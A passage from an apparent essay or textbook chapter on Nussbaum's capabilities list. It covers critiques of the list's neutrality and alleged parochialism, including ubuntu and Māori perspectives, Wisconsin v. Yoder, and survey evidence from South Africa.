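Lowry also defends this departure with the neutralists' own reasons. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that public debate about good ways of life puts minorities at a disadvantage, because they must defend their practices in terms the majority sets. Neutrality is supposed to protect them from this. If it also prevents the state from recognising what disabled people lack, concern for vulnerable groups can be a reason to relax it. That reason does not extend to general subsidies, which do not aim to correct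 an injustice.

The argument that some judgement of value is needed is persuasive, but a list made for good reasons can still favour the majority. Lowry expects such a list to put ramps in residential streets before ramps on ships, and to serve people with well-known disabilities better than people with unpopular ones. The list may also include activities that people with a certain trait do not miss, and so wrongly describe those people as disadvantaged. Lowry proposes giving more weight to the opinions and experience of people who have the trait. That would help a deaf person who is content to be deaf, but it is awkward in Ruth's case, because she says she does not miss the choir.

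## Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, from "thick vague theory" to political principle

Lowry's public list would cover only the activities from which disability should not exclude anyone. Nussbaum had already drawn up a much broader list of what every citizen should be able to do and be. In *Aristotelian Social Democracy* (1990), she defended it as an outline of a good human life. By 2000 the list was still similar, but she now defended it as a set of political principles that people of any faith could accept.

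### Thick but vague

Nussbaum thought that Rawls's thin theory left out what a government most needs to know, namely what people should be able to do. Without some idea of this, officials cannot tell how much money a person needs, or whether she needs something else. Nussbaum contrasted her approach with those of liberals who aim at more wealth, more welfare or an equal division of resources.

She also thought a thin theory was too weak to deal with long-standing injustice. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, quotes her later remark that "liberalism has to take a stand about what is good for people". In many countries, for example, women have a legal right to vote but may face violence if they leave home to use it. A measure of legal rights and household income could miss this threat.

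Nussbaum called her alternative a "thick vague" conception of the good. It is thick because it covers the ends of human life in all its main areas, not only useful means. It is vague because it describes those ends in general terms, which people can fill in differently. Ruth, for example, should be able to enjoy other people's company, whether she finds it in a choir, a church or a pub.

The theory has two levels. The first describes the human form of life. People die, and they have bodies that need food and shelter. They feel pleasure and pain, start out as helpless infants, make plans, depend on one another, live among other species, and play. The second lists the capabilities a society should secure for creatures who live like this, such as being able to live to the end of a complete life.

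Getting from one level to the other requires a value judgement. A monk and a hedonist can agree that everyone dies, but it does not follow that an early death is a misfortune, still less that a government should try to prevent it.

Nussbaum had earlier found a model for this kind of theory in Aristotle (*Non-Relative Virtues*, 1987). He begins with an area of experience that nobody can avoid, such as the fear of death, and defines a virtue only as whatever it is to act well in that area. People can then argue about what acting well is. Aristotle thought the right attitude to one's own worth was "greatness of soul", while Christians thought it was humility. On Nussbaum's reading, they were giving rival answers to the same question. She admits that Aristotle's name for this virtue already favours the Greek answer, and would prefer a word "more truly neutral among the competing specifications".

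Naming an area of life neutrally is fairly easy. People can agree, for example, that everybody has some attitude to their own worth without agreeing on which attitude is right. A list of what governments should secure cannot be neutral in the same way, because whoever adopts it has already partly decided what a good life is.

### Human nature without metaphysics

Nussbaum proposed finding out what belongs to the human form of life by consulting the myths and stories in which people of many times and places have described what it is to be human. She also suggested asking what changes a person could go through and still be a human being, and what must be present for us to recognise a life as human.

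Nussbaum insisted that the results would be "emphatically not metaphysical" (quoted in Knoll, 2014, *How Aristotelian is Martha Nussbaum's «Aristotelian Social Democracy»?*). She meant that they would come from how human beings have understood and evaluated themselves, and not from anything outside human history. This was a sensible precaution, because if the list depended on a theory of the soul or of nature's purposes, anyone who rejected the theory could reject the list.

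Knoll doubts that Nussbaum followed her own method of comparing the world's stories. He thinks she took her list of common human features from the areas of experience that Aristotle uses to introduce the virtues. If he is right, the list may still be accurate, but agreement between cultures cannot count as evidence for it until somebody has looked for that agreement.

Knoll also questions whether Nussbaum avoided metaphysics, because of what she says about undeveloped abilities. Aristotle thought that a city should give its flutes to those who can play them, not to the rich or the well born. Nussbaum extends the point to people who could learn. She distinguishes **basic capabilities**, the natural equipment that makes learning possible, from **internal capabilities**, the abilities a person has already developed. A **combined capability** is an internal capability plus the outside conditions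 for using it, so a trained flautist has it only if she also has a flute and nobody forbids her to play. In her view, governments should secure combined capabilities, and people have a claim to them because of their basic ones. Knoll quotes a passage in which Nussbaum writes that basic capabilities "reach towards" activity, and that without it they are "cut off, fruitless, incomplete".

This sounds like Aristotle's belief that natural things strive to fulfil their potential, which many people no longer hold. Knoll expects Nussbaum to answer that she is making a value judgement from within human life, not reporting a fact about nature. That is a good answer, and she needs it anyway, because people also have a natural potential for cruelty, which nobody thinks governments should develop. But it means that the list depends on someone's judgement about which potentials are worth developing, as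 well as on human nature.

Katzer also argues that Nussbaum's method does not support everything on her list. Nussbaum wants every society to guarantee equal liberties and a share in political decisions. But a slave in ancient Rome who had no say in politics was still recognisably human, so asking what makes a life human cannot show that people need a vote. The world's stories do not give equality much support either. Katzer mentions the Roman fable of Menenius Agrippa, which compares society to a body whose parts have different places, and Nietzsche's praise of the strong individual who rules over others. We could leave such sources out only if we had some other reason for preferring equality.

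### The ten capabilities

Sen never adopted a fixed list, because he wanted people to settle the matter by public discussion. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that he needs one if he wants to say what justice requires. Freedoms can conflict. For example, the freedom of the rich to give large sums to political campaigns makes other people's votes count for less. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it, as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum replies that the freedom to rape one's wife without punishment is unjust by definition.

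We cannot find out which freedoms matter by asking what people would pay for them. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum concludes that we have to look at what each freedom allows people to do. The 2003 version of her list contains ten capabilities.

1. **Life:** living to the end of a human life of normal length.
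2. **Bodily health:** having good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely and being safe from violence, including sexual and domestic violence, with opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice in reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using the mind in ways that an adequate education has cultivated, with freedom of expression and worship, and being able to enjoy pleasant experiences and avoid useless pain.
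5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude and justified anger, without a development blighted by fear.
6. **Practical reason:** forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the planning of one's life.
7. **Affiliation:** living with and towards others, and being treated as someone whose worth is equal to theirs.
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and the world of nature.
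9. **Play:** laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, and being able to hold property and look for work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special role because she thinks they should shape how people exercise all the other capabilities. A prisoner whose guards feed her well, but who never chooses her food and always eats alone, is well nourished but does not eat in a fully human way. The entry on work applies the same idea. Tomas should be able to use his judgement in his job and have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers, so a well-paid welding job that allowed neither would still leave him short of this capability.

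Nussbaum has revised her list over the years. The 1990 version included being able to live one's own life and nobody else's, an idea that now appears mainly in the entry on control over one's environment. After talking with women's activists in India, she gave more prominence to bodily integrity, property, employment and freedom from humiliation in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She still describes the list as open to revision, but that does not settle whether the right people have had a say in it.

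### A minimum of each

Nussbaum argues that a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold of each capability. This threshold is a distributive rule, and someone could accept her list as a measure of advantage but prefer another rule, such as equal capabilities for all.

She also holds that if people fall below the threshold on one capability, that is an injustice "no matter how high they are on all the others". Suppose we score two countries out of ten on health and political participation, with a threshold of five for each. One country scores nine on health and three on participation, and the other scores five on both. The first has the higher average, six against five, but only the second meets Nussbaum's standard. A government with little money may have to attend to some capabilities before others, but it may not treat excellent hospitals as compensation for the lack of a vote.

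This rule protects people from having their claims outweighed, though it does not always help an official choose between claims. If Ruth is below the threshold for affiliation and Tomas is below the threshold for control over his environment, Nussbaum's theory implies that both have a claim of justice. But the theory does not settle whose claim the council should meet first if it can afford only one grant.

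The council would also have to decide where to set the thresholds. Ruth can still talk to one person in a quiet room, and reasonable people may disagree about whether that is enough. Nussbaum leaves much of the detail to each country's citizens, legislators and courts. Knoll notes that the philosopher Richard Arneson thinks any such threshold would be arbitrary. This seems too strong, since nobody would call the choice between solitary confinement and a weekly visitor arbitrary. But it is hard to see what would justify one exact point over another nearby.

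### From human nature to human dignity

In her later work, Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. To test a capability, people imagine a life without it and ask whether that life would be worthy of a human being. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements* (2008), she gives dignity a key role in explaining why all citizens are entitled to a threshold level of the ten capabilities.

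Nussbaum now offers the list "for political purposes only", without basing it on metaphysical ideas that divide people by culture or religion. She takes from Rawls the hope of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles without having to accept each other's reasons. The farming community might support the capability for affiliation because it believes God made people for fellowship, and an atheist might support it because lonely people are miserable.

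Nussbaum gives several other reasons to think that the list respects people who disagree. It includes freedom of speech, association and conscience. Its wording is general, so Germany and the United States can protect free speech in different ways, and it is open to revision. She thinks the list is justified everywhere, but not that this entitles one country to impose it on another. These are good reasons to trust the list in practice, but a list could have all these features and still depend on one view of the good life.

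Her distinction between capability and functioning does more to win people over. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics. Compulsory voting would violate their faith, but Nussbaum says they can support other citizens' right to vote. Similarly, the monk can accept that people should be able to own property, although he has promised not to.

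This argument works for people who do not want to use an option themselves, but not for those who think nobody should have it. For example, a man who believes God forbids women to hold office will not be reassured to hear that no woman has to stand for election.

Nussbaum expects agreement only among people who discuss the list free from "intimidation and hierarchy" and who start from the idea of human dignity. Katzer objects that this idea, as people now use it, already means that all human beings have the same moral status. People who start there will agree on equal liberties and a ban on discrimination, but because they already believe in equality, not because of anything they have learned about the human good. Katzer does not dispute that belief, but objects that Nussbaum assumes what her account of human capabilities was supposed to justify.

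Rawls is in much the same position, since he derives his later list of primary goods from an ideal of free and equal citizens. Neither metric is neutral towards people who reject equality. It is harder to tell whether Nussbaum also relies on a view of the good life that people who believe in equality could reject.

### Barclay's objection

In *What kind of liberal is Martha Nussbaum?*, the philosopher Linda Barclay (2003) considers Nussbaum a comprehensive liberal, someone who bases political principles on a doctrine about how to live. Sławiński (2017) describes the argument and Nussbaum's reply in *Liberalizm Marthy C. Nussbaum*.

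Barclay asks why Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and not functionings. If friendship is part of a fully human life, then a person who has turned down every chance of friendship has a poorer life than she might have had. So friendship itself seems to matter, rather than the chance of it. Nussbaum can answer that forced friendship is not friendship. But this reply does not work for everything on her list, since compulsory exercise could make people healthier whether or not they agreed to it. Barclay thinks Nussbaum stops at capabilities because she believes, like Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, that people should choose their own lives. Barclay considers that belief a doctrine about how to live.

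Barclay also argues that Rawls treats primary goods purely as means, whereas Nussbaum holds that the central capabilities have value in themselves. Barclay further argues that Rawls built his theory on ideas already present in Western democracies, while Nussbaum only hopes that people everywhere will come to accept her theory, as Barclay says everyone who proposes a political theory does.

Nussbaum replied in the same issue of the journal. She said she had borrowed ideas from Aristotle and Marx without adopting the rest of their philosophies, just as Rawls had borrowed from Kant. She also pointed out, correctly, that Rawls's later primary goods are not means to just any end. As for agreement, she cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters came from different religions and nations but agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on a theory of them. The declaration shows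 that such agreement is possible, but not that people would also agree on her ten capabilities.

Her main reply is that she limits governments to promoting capabilities out of respect for people who disagree, not because she thinks a self-chosen life is better. She distinguishes three ideas that philosophers have combined under the name "autonomy": that morality does not need God, that each person is the final judge of her own conduct, and that people should be able to reflect critically on their lives. She thinks many religious people could not accept the first two, so her list includes only the third. A nun who leaves every important decision to her superior can therefore live by Nussbaum's principles without believing that she ought to decide for herself.

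This answers Barclay's question about Colin. A government can refuse to make him exercise because he is entitled to disagree about how to live, without claiming that choosing for himself makes his life better. The reply works less well for children, who have to practise critical reflection to become capable of it. Johnson (2014), in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?*, argues that practical reason, as Nussbaum describes it, can require people to support activities they morally disapprove of. The farming parents might be in this position if a school taught their son to question the elders. They could accept that other families want such lessons, but they would find it hard to see the lessons as merely an option for their son, since the lessons might lead him to leave the community.

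### Which disagreements deserve respect

Nussbaum developed her defence further in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism*, where she opposes the views of Isaiah Berlin and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. As Nussbaum (2011) explains, Raz thinks that autonomy is the central value and that people need an adequate range of options to have it. He therefore asks them to accept that there are many incompatible ways of living, all of them morally good.

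Most religious people do not believe this, and neither do many atheists. They hold their views because they think the alternatives are mistaken. Nussbaum argues that a state founded on Raz's doctrine would treat them as second-class citizens even if it left them alone, because its institutions would imply every day that they were wrong. The state could also try to convert them. She compares such a state to one with an established church, and thinks it makes no difference if the official doctrine is secular.

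The argument is persuasive, because a government can protect a mosque without judging whether Islam is as good as its rivals. But a citizen who thinks that God has placed men above women could make the same complaint about a constitution based on equal dignity. Nussbaum has to explain why his disagreement counts for less than the believer's disagreement with Raz.

Nussbaum defines reasonable citizens as those who respect their fellow citizens as equals. Rawls also set intellectual requirements, for example that a reasonable doctrine be coherent and belong to a tradition of thought that responds to argument. According to Sławiński, Nussbaum thinks these requirements would exclude believers in New Age ideas and, taken strictly, Christians and Jews as well. Under her definition, someone who believes in astrology is reasonable if he respects his fellow citizens as equals, but someone who thinks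 women should have fewer rights is not, even if his theology is sophisticated.

This definition is broader than Rawls's, but it makes agreement on the list harder to reach. Anyone who respects others as equals now counts as reasonable, even if they reject one of the ten capabilities. Johnson describes a dilemma in which Nussbaum can either shorten the list until all reasonable people could accept it or keep the full list and apply it only to those who already accept it. She wants neither, because she hopes to reform societies in which many people would object to the full list.

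Johnson proposes giving up political liberalism. He thinks Nussbaum should say that the capabilities are worth securing because of their own value, whether or not everyone agrees, and then put them into practice tactfully, with respect for people's traditions. This would be a more straightforward defence of the list than hers, but it would abandon neutrality of justification. She would also have to tell some religious citizens the same thing she does not want Raz to tell them.

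### Brooks's third way

In *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, the political philosopher Thom Brooks thinks that Nussbaum's list can remain part of political liberalism if it is used as the account of primary goods. He adopts Sen's plan to build capabilities into primary goods, which Nussbaum had rejected because she thought it would require a major overhaul of Rawls's theory.

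Brooks argues that this would meet both of Rawls's objections to Sen. Rawls objected that nobody could measure the full range of people's capabilities, but a list of ten, with a threshold for each, is much more definite than Sen's proposal. Rawls also objected that capabilities depend on a comprehensive doctrine. Brooks answers that primary goods are themselves a view of what people need, so Rawls has to show that reasonable people could not accept capabilities, not merely that capabilities are thicker than primary goods.

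But Brooks does not think the list could gain an overlapping consensus as it stands. Bodily integrity includes reproductive choice, which Catholic teaching does not fully accept, and the Puritans did not regard leisure as a good. He thinks citizens should settle such matters by giving one another reasons that all of them can consider, and that Nussbaum prevents that discussion by putting her answers on the list from the start.

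The first half of the proposal is more convincing than the second. Nussbaum's list would make Sen's approach easier to use, and it would let a Rawlsian government notice that Nadia cannot get into town. But moving the list does not remove the disagreement about what is on it. Rawls wanted citizens to agree on his whole political conception of justice, including the primary goods. A Catholic who cannot accept reproductive choice as a shared principle has no better reason to accept it as part of the standard the state uses to decide who is badly off. A threshold does not settle the disagreement either, because it limits how much of each capability people can claim, not which capabilities count.

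Brooks also suggests describing the capabilities in thinner terms. If the entry on bodily integrity did not mention reproduction, more people could accept it. But then a woman who could not get contraception would not count as worse off under the list alone, and her claim would depend on what her fellow citizens decided.

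## The charge that Nussbaum's list is parochial

The Catholics and Puritans who might object to parts of Nussbaum's list belong to traditions that also shaped her own. Critics who start from more distant traditions object that the whole list is parochial. They may mean that its ideas came from one culture, that its content suits only one culture, or that an American philosopher has no authority to settle it for everyone else. These charges need different evidence, because a committee with members from every continent might write a list that suited only city dwellers, while one professor in Chicago might write a list that suited everybody and still have no right to impose it.

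### Where the ideas came from

Nussbaum has always acknowledged that she took her idea of fully human functioning from Aristotle and Marx. But the origin of an idea is weak evidence about whom it suits. The digits Europeans use came from India, and they work just as well in Europe. Ideas about how to live are more likely than digits to carry assumptions with them, so it is reasonable to look for such assumptions in Nussbaum's list, but a critic who thinks they are there still has to identify an item that depends on them.

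People are also selective about which ideas they call foreign. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), the Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan describes how people in India dismiss feminists as Westernised while accepting many other things from the West. Her own feminism began with seeing her mother's life at home, long before she knew any feminist theory.

Nussbaum thinks talk of capabilities has an advantage here over talk of human rights, which many people regard as a Western invention. She and Sen think they are mistaken, because the ideas behind human rights have roots in many traditions. She argues that people in every culture ask what they are able to do and what opportunities they have. That is probably true, but people in two villages may both ask what their daughters will be able to do and disagree about whether that should include owning land.

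Nussbaum's list also departs from American arrangements. She prefers the model of the Indian Constitution, which states rights as things that citizens have, to that of the US Constitution, which mostly lists things the government may not do. Amendments to the Indian Constitution also guarantee women a third of the seats on village councils. Nussbaum's reason is that a woman whose relatives threaten her if she goes out to vote needs more than a government that leaves her alone. She also thinks the United States is wrong not to recognise a right to health care. But an American can disagree with her country's laws and still share its assumptions, so the items need checking one at a time.

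### Planning one's own life

The capability for practical reason includes critical reflection about planning one's life. Some societies severely restrict choices such as whom to marry and how to make a living, but Katzer finds it preposterous to suppose that people anywhere are unable to think about them. He adds that if we met intelligent beings who could not make reasoned choices at all, we would regard them as profoundly different from us.

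The basic ability is not Western, but Nussbaum asks for more than that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes the central intuition behind her list as the idea of a free person who constructs her way of life in cooperation with others, rather than "merely following, or being shaped by, others". Many people, though, think letting others shape one's life is a large part of living well.

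Nimi Hoffmann and Thaddeus Metz make a version of this criticism in *What Can the Capabilities Approach Learn from an Ubuntu Ethic?* (2017). Ubuntu is the southern African idea that a person's humanity depends on her relationships with others. According to Hoffmann and Metz, capability theorists find value in individuals and what they can do, whereas an ubuntu ethic finds it in fellowship between people.

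Suppose Thandi, who lives in Durban, is offered a job in another city. She and her aunts and uncles decide together that she should stay near her grandmother, and she turns the job down. Nussbaum can easily accept this. She wants each item on her list to be open to different interpretations, and deciding with one's family is one way of planning a life, while affiliation is also on the list.

But suppose the family quarrels and stops meeting. Thandi and her relatives all have friends, neighbours and churches, so each of them may still be above the threshold for affiliation. Yet on an ubuntu ethic, something of fundamental value has been lost, and it did not belong to any one of them.

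Ingrid Robeyns has answered the complaint that capability theorists are too individualistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes the claim that only individuals ultimately matter morally from the claim that we can explain everything in society by looking at individuals. Capability theorists accept only the first, so they can recognise how much people depend on one another. This is a good answer to critics who think capability theorists have forgotten about families, but it does not answer Hoffmann and Metz, because an ubuntu ethic of the kind they describe denies that only individuals ultimately matter morally.

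### Education and property

The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in *Poverty, Well‐Being, and Gender* (2003) that parts of Nussbaum's list reflected the life of a highly educated and artistic Western woman more than the concerns of the poor women Nussbaum had met in India. The most likely example is the entry on senses, imagination and thought. It mentions scientific training and the enjoyment of literary and musical works, and the 2000 version also included the search for the ultimate meaning of life, which Nussbaum had dropped by 2003.

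A woman who spends two hours a day fetching water may well want a tap before she wants music. That is a fair criticism of the list's emphasis, but it doesn't show that valuing education is a Western preference. The same woman may want her daughter to be able to read the label on a medicine bottle or the terms of a loan. The assumption that her daughter should learn this at school, for a particular number of years, seems more local.

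Nussbaum gave control over property more prominence on her list because of what she learned from activists in India, even though it sounds like the most Western item. A widow there may have to leave her home if her husband's brothers hold the title to it. Nussbaum cites the Indian economist Bina Agarwal on women's need for equal access to land, and criticises early decisions of India's Supreme Court that protected large landowners under laws that discriminated against women.

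New Zealand's history gives a better reason to suspect that the list is parochial. From 1865 a Native Land Court converted land that Māori kin groups had held in common into individual titles that could be sold, and Māori lost a great deal of land as a result. Nussbaum says that people should be able to hold property on an equal basis with others. This could cover members of a tribe who own land together, but an official could also take it to mean that each member should be able to own a separate plot. If one member then sells hers, the others no longer have the common land, although all of them have the capability to hold property. The wording allows both customs, so whoever interprets it has to choose between them.

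### A river as a relative

Nussbaum's eighth capability, living with concern for and in relation to animals, plants and nature, may appeal to people who think that Western societies neglect the natural world. Māori philosophy, as the Māori philosopher Krushil Watene explains it in *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, goes further. It understands well-being and justice mainly in terms of relationships and the responsibilities that come with them. Whakapapa, or genealogy, connects people with their ancestors and also with rivers, mountains and other living things. Kaitiakitanga is the responsibility to look after them. People and places therefore flourish together.

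Watene argues that capability theories cannot fully express Māori values about nature. Sen values nature in relation to human agency, and Nussbaum in relation to human dignity. Many Māori would say that they protect a river because they are related to it, and neither Sen nor Nussbaum gives that reason.

New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017. The Māori of the river have a saying that means "I am the river, and the river is me". Nussbaum could treat the law as New Zealand's way of securing the eighth capability, since she expects countries to interpret the list in light of their own histories.

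That would allow the law but not explain its purpose. Suppose a company diverted a river of this kind, and the government gave the people who lived beside it free access to another river, just as clean and full of fish. They could still live in relation to the natural world as well as before, so by the usual reading of Nussbaum's list they would be no worse off. But by their own account they would have lost a relative. The list would then fail the test of neutrality of ranking, and access to nature in general could not correct this.

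Nussbaum could revise the entry, and she has already extended her theory. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that individual animals have claims of justice too. But a river has no capabilities of its own, so including it would mean changing the list's foundation as well as its entries. A list that described rivers as ancestors would also seem parochial to a Kansas farmer who thinks of rivers as water. Watene doesn't ask for such a list. She thinks the capability approach can help make room for a conversation between these views, although it cannot cover everything Māori would want to bring to it.

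### Who may draw up a list

Even if every item on Nussbaum's list suited everybody, people could still ask why she should be the one to choose them. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) refuses to defend "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities" that theorists have chosen without public discussion. He gives two main reasons, which would be good ones wherever the theorist came from. First, people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or deciding what human rights there are, and each purpose needs its own selection and weights. Second, a "fixed and final" list could not benefit from what people learn later.

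Objections to a final, all-purpose list count for less against Nussbaum than they might seem to. Her list is open to revision, and she uses it for particular purposes: to compare the quality of people's lives and as a basis for constitutional principles. It is still disputed whether a theorist may say what justice requires before the public has discussed it. Nussbaum points out that Gandhi and Martin Luther King made justified moral claims long before most people accepted them. By making those claims, they contributed to public discussion. But Gandhi and King also led movements of people who shared their situation, while Nussbaum was writing about women whose lives were very different from hers.

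The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar objected in 2006 to how Nussbaum decides whose opinions count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum mainly tests theories against firm moral intuitions, such as that rape damages human dignity. She also uses people's desires as secondary support, but only if they are "informed", which requires, among other things, that they were formed in conditions of dignity. Jaggar argues that this gives those who already accept the list "final authority" to judge the moral worth of what others say.

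If a farming mother says wives should obey their husbands, a defender of the list may attribute her view to her upbringing. The defender's belief in equality also comes partly from upbringing, but Nussbaum's method gives the defender no particular reason to examine it. Jaggar is right to object to this difference in treatment, although it doesn't follow that wives should obey their husbands.

Jaggar has also criticised Nussbaum and Okin for suggesting that local traditions are the main cause of injustice to women in poor countries. She thinks this underestimates the effect of a Western-dominated world economy. A theorist in a rich country who assesses how far other governments fall short may never ask what her own government has done to keep women in those countries poor.

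Okin asked in her title who gets heard, and Nussbaum replied in *On Hearing Women's Voices* (2004). Nussbaum shares Sen's worry about adaptive preferences, so she does not compile her list simply by asking people what they want. This worry is reasonable, but it also weakens the evidence she gets from people who agree with her. If we discount an Indian woman's wish to defer to her husband because of the conditions in which she formed it, we may have to discount her wish to own land too.

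Jaggar does not want to abandon capabilities, but she would justify them chiefly through a discussion in which everyone affected could challenge the list, an approach known as discourse ethics. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* accepts her criticism of Nussbaum's methods and proposes discourse ethics as a better foundation for the same capabilities.

### Claassen's defence of philosophers

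The philosopher Rutger Claassen thinks Nussbaum's critics misunderstand what a philosopher does by proposing a list. In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), he separates doubts about whether philosophers know enough to write a list from doubts about whether they have the political standing to write one. Someone who knows little about farming may write a bad list for farmers, but publishing it does not take away their votes.

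Claassen also argues that Sen cannot do without philosophy, because anyone who leaves the choice of capabilities to democracy needs a theory of democracy. Before a village can vote on its list, somebody has to decide whether women may speak at the meeting and whether their votes count equally. Whoever says yes has already assumed something like Nussbaum's capabilities for affiliation and political control. This argument doesn't support every item on Nussbaum's list, since a village could hold a fair meeting and still leave out play.

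Claassen claims that the philosophical position respects democracy more than the democratic position does, because a philosopher's list has to go through public decisions like any other proposal. Sen's supporters assume that it would bypass them. Claassen is right about a list that Nussbaum publishes in an article, but less clearly right about one that a country puts in its constitution, as she hopes every country will. Citizens may adopt the constitution by a vote, but their grandchildren will find it much harder to remove an item than it was to add one. Any constitutional right has this drawback, including the rights that protect minorities like the farming community.

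He adds that a philosopher who tries to correct her own ignorance may attract more political criticism. If she writes from her study, she is plainly giving an opinion, but if she travels and reports what she has heard, people may ask whether she listened to the right people. Nussbaum seems to have had this experience with Okin.

Others think the two sides have exaggerated their differences. In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) argues that the contrast does not help people who want to use the capability approach. He thinks philosophers overestimate how much theory such people need, while supporters of democratic selection could learn from the problems philosophers raise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has found at least fourteen methods of choosing capabilities in the literature, some of which combine theory with consultation.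 Ruth and Tomas's council could take Nussbaum's list as a draft, ask residents what was missing and publish its reasons for any changes.

### The farming family goes to court

Nussbaum's best-known answer to the charge of parochialism is that people are free not to use the capabilities on her list, as the Amish are free not to vote. This answer is much less useful to parents who want to end their children's schooling at fourteen.

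In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered such a case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Three fathers from Amish and Amish Mennonite churches had kept children of fourteen and fifteen at home after the eighth grade, and a local court had fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had an interest in preparing children to support themselves and take part in politics. But he thought another year or two of school would add little to the practical training Amish children received at home.

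Children have to practise other capabilities besides critical reflection in order to acquire them. To be able to read at thirty, a child usually has to practise reading at seven, whether or not she feels like it. Nussbaum accepts this. In *Women and Human Development*, she defends compulsory primary and secondary education because adults need it for many of their choices. She says in the Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* that even free speech needs an education system as well as laws that protect speakers.

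For children, Nussbaum's principle of "capability, not functioning" often means requiring the functioning now so that they have the capability later. The Amish father can decline to vote, but if the state follows Nussbaum's advice, his daughter can't decline to study. He may reasonably say that a child's upbringing is exactly what he and the state disagree about. The school would prepare her to choose among many ways of life during the same years in which he wants to prepare her for Amish life.

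The judges noticed that the children might not want what their fathers wanted. Justice Byron White agreed with the decision but remarked that some Amish children might wish to become ballet dancers or computer programmers. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had told the trial court that she herself objected to high school for religious reasons. He thought the court should have asked the other two. Asking them would be fairer than ignoring them, but a fourteen-year-old girl who has always lived among the Amish may say no to high school for the same reason that Ruth says she doesn't miss her choir.

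Imagine two cousins in the farming community. Eli leaves school at fourteen, while Anna's parents let her stay until she is eighteen. At thirty both are farming, devout and content. By Nussbaum's list Anna is better off, because she could have trained as a nurse, whereas Eli would have had to finish school first. Eli's parents think Anna is worse off, because she spent four years learning to regard her faith as one option among several, and they believe this makes it harder to serve God. If their view is reasonable, the list fails on neutrality of ranking, even though Anna has not used the opportunity that gives her the higher rank.

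The opportunity can also affect people who never wanted it. At the trial John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community in the United States. He may have been too pessimistic, but departures could still harm those who stay. Suppose forty households pay one another's hospital bills instead of buying insurance. The bills come to 80,000 a year, so each household pays 2,000. If fifteen households of mostly healthy young people leave and the bills stay the same, the remaining twenty-five will have to pay 3,200 each. There will also be fewer people to help raise a barn or for the young to marry. The departures would therefore change the Amish life open to those who stay, even though they would be as free as before to live it.

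Some of these changes are welcome, since elders who know that people can leave have a reason to treat them better. Okin argued in another essay, *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), that a formal right to leave is of little use to girls who have had less education than their brothers and marry young. A critic can reject Nussbaum's authority to write the list and still defend an item on it. Okin doubted that Nussbaum had listened enough to poor women, but she did not think that a community's customs justified leaving its daughters without the means to go.

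Nussbaum would say that the community's survival cannot justify keeping Anna at home, because her theory treats each person as an end, not as a means to others' ends. This is a powerful reason when a girl wants to leave. But it is also a moral position about individuals and groups, which the farming parents may dispute if they think Anna and her community cannot flourish apart.

Rawls faces the same difficulty, though he requires less of schools. In *Political Liberalism*, he asks that children learn about their constitutional rights, so that they know, for example, that leaving their religion is not a crime. He admits that even this may in effect educate them towards a liberal view of life, and says we have to accept such consequences, often with regret.

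How much the state must require depends partly on the details of the theory. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) identifies five categories of cases in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functioning itself, and argues that some of them tend to expand. He thinks this expansion is easier to control if the list is short, the thresholds are low, and people bear some responsibility for choices that cost them their capabilities. Eli did not choose to leave school, so the point about responsibility does not apply to him. If the threshold were only literacy, arithmetic and a knowledge of his rights, his eight years of school might meet it and his parents could keep their custom, but they could not keep it if the threshold also included being able to start training as a nurse at eighteen.

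## Whether people in different societies name the same things

The farming parents and the people of the Whanganui River give us reason to doubt that Nussbaum's list suits everybody, but we can't tell from a few hard cases how common such disagreement is. Nussbaum hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the list for different reasons. Whether they would support it is partly a question of fact, and several groups of researchers have asked people what they think a good life needs.

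People's answers depend on how researchers ask. Someone who sees "play" on an interviewer's card may well agree that it matters, though she might never have mentioned it herself. People who name the same things can still disagree about how much each one matters. Ruth and Tomas might both name health, work and company, but the council would still not know whether to buy the hearing aids or the welding course.

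### What people name without a list

*Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being* (Clark, 2005) describes interviews held in 1998 with a random sample of 157 people in two poor South African communities. Wallacedene was a new township outside Cape Town, where most residents were black migrant workers and their families. Murraysburg was an isolated village where most people were Coloured, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry, and many had no job. The interviewers first asked open questions, such as what the most important aspects of a good life were, and only then asked people to assess items the researchers had chosen.

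Clark (2003), in *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being*, concludes from surveys in a village and a township that most people share a vision of development, and that this vision does not fundamentally conflict with most of the capabilities Nussbaum and Sen recommend. This is encouraging for Nussbaum, because the two communities differed in culture, race and occupation. But the agreement is weak, because her list could be compatible with everything people said and still contain items that none of them would have thought of.

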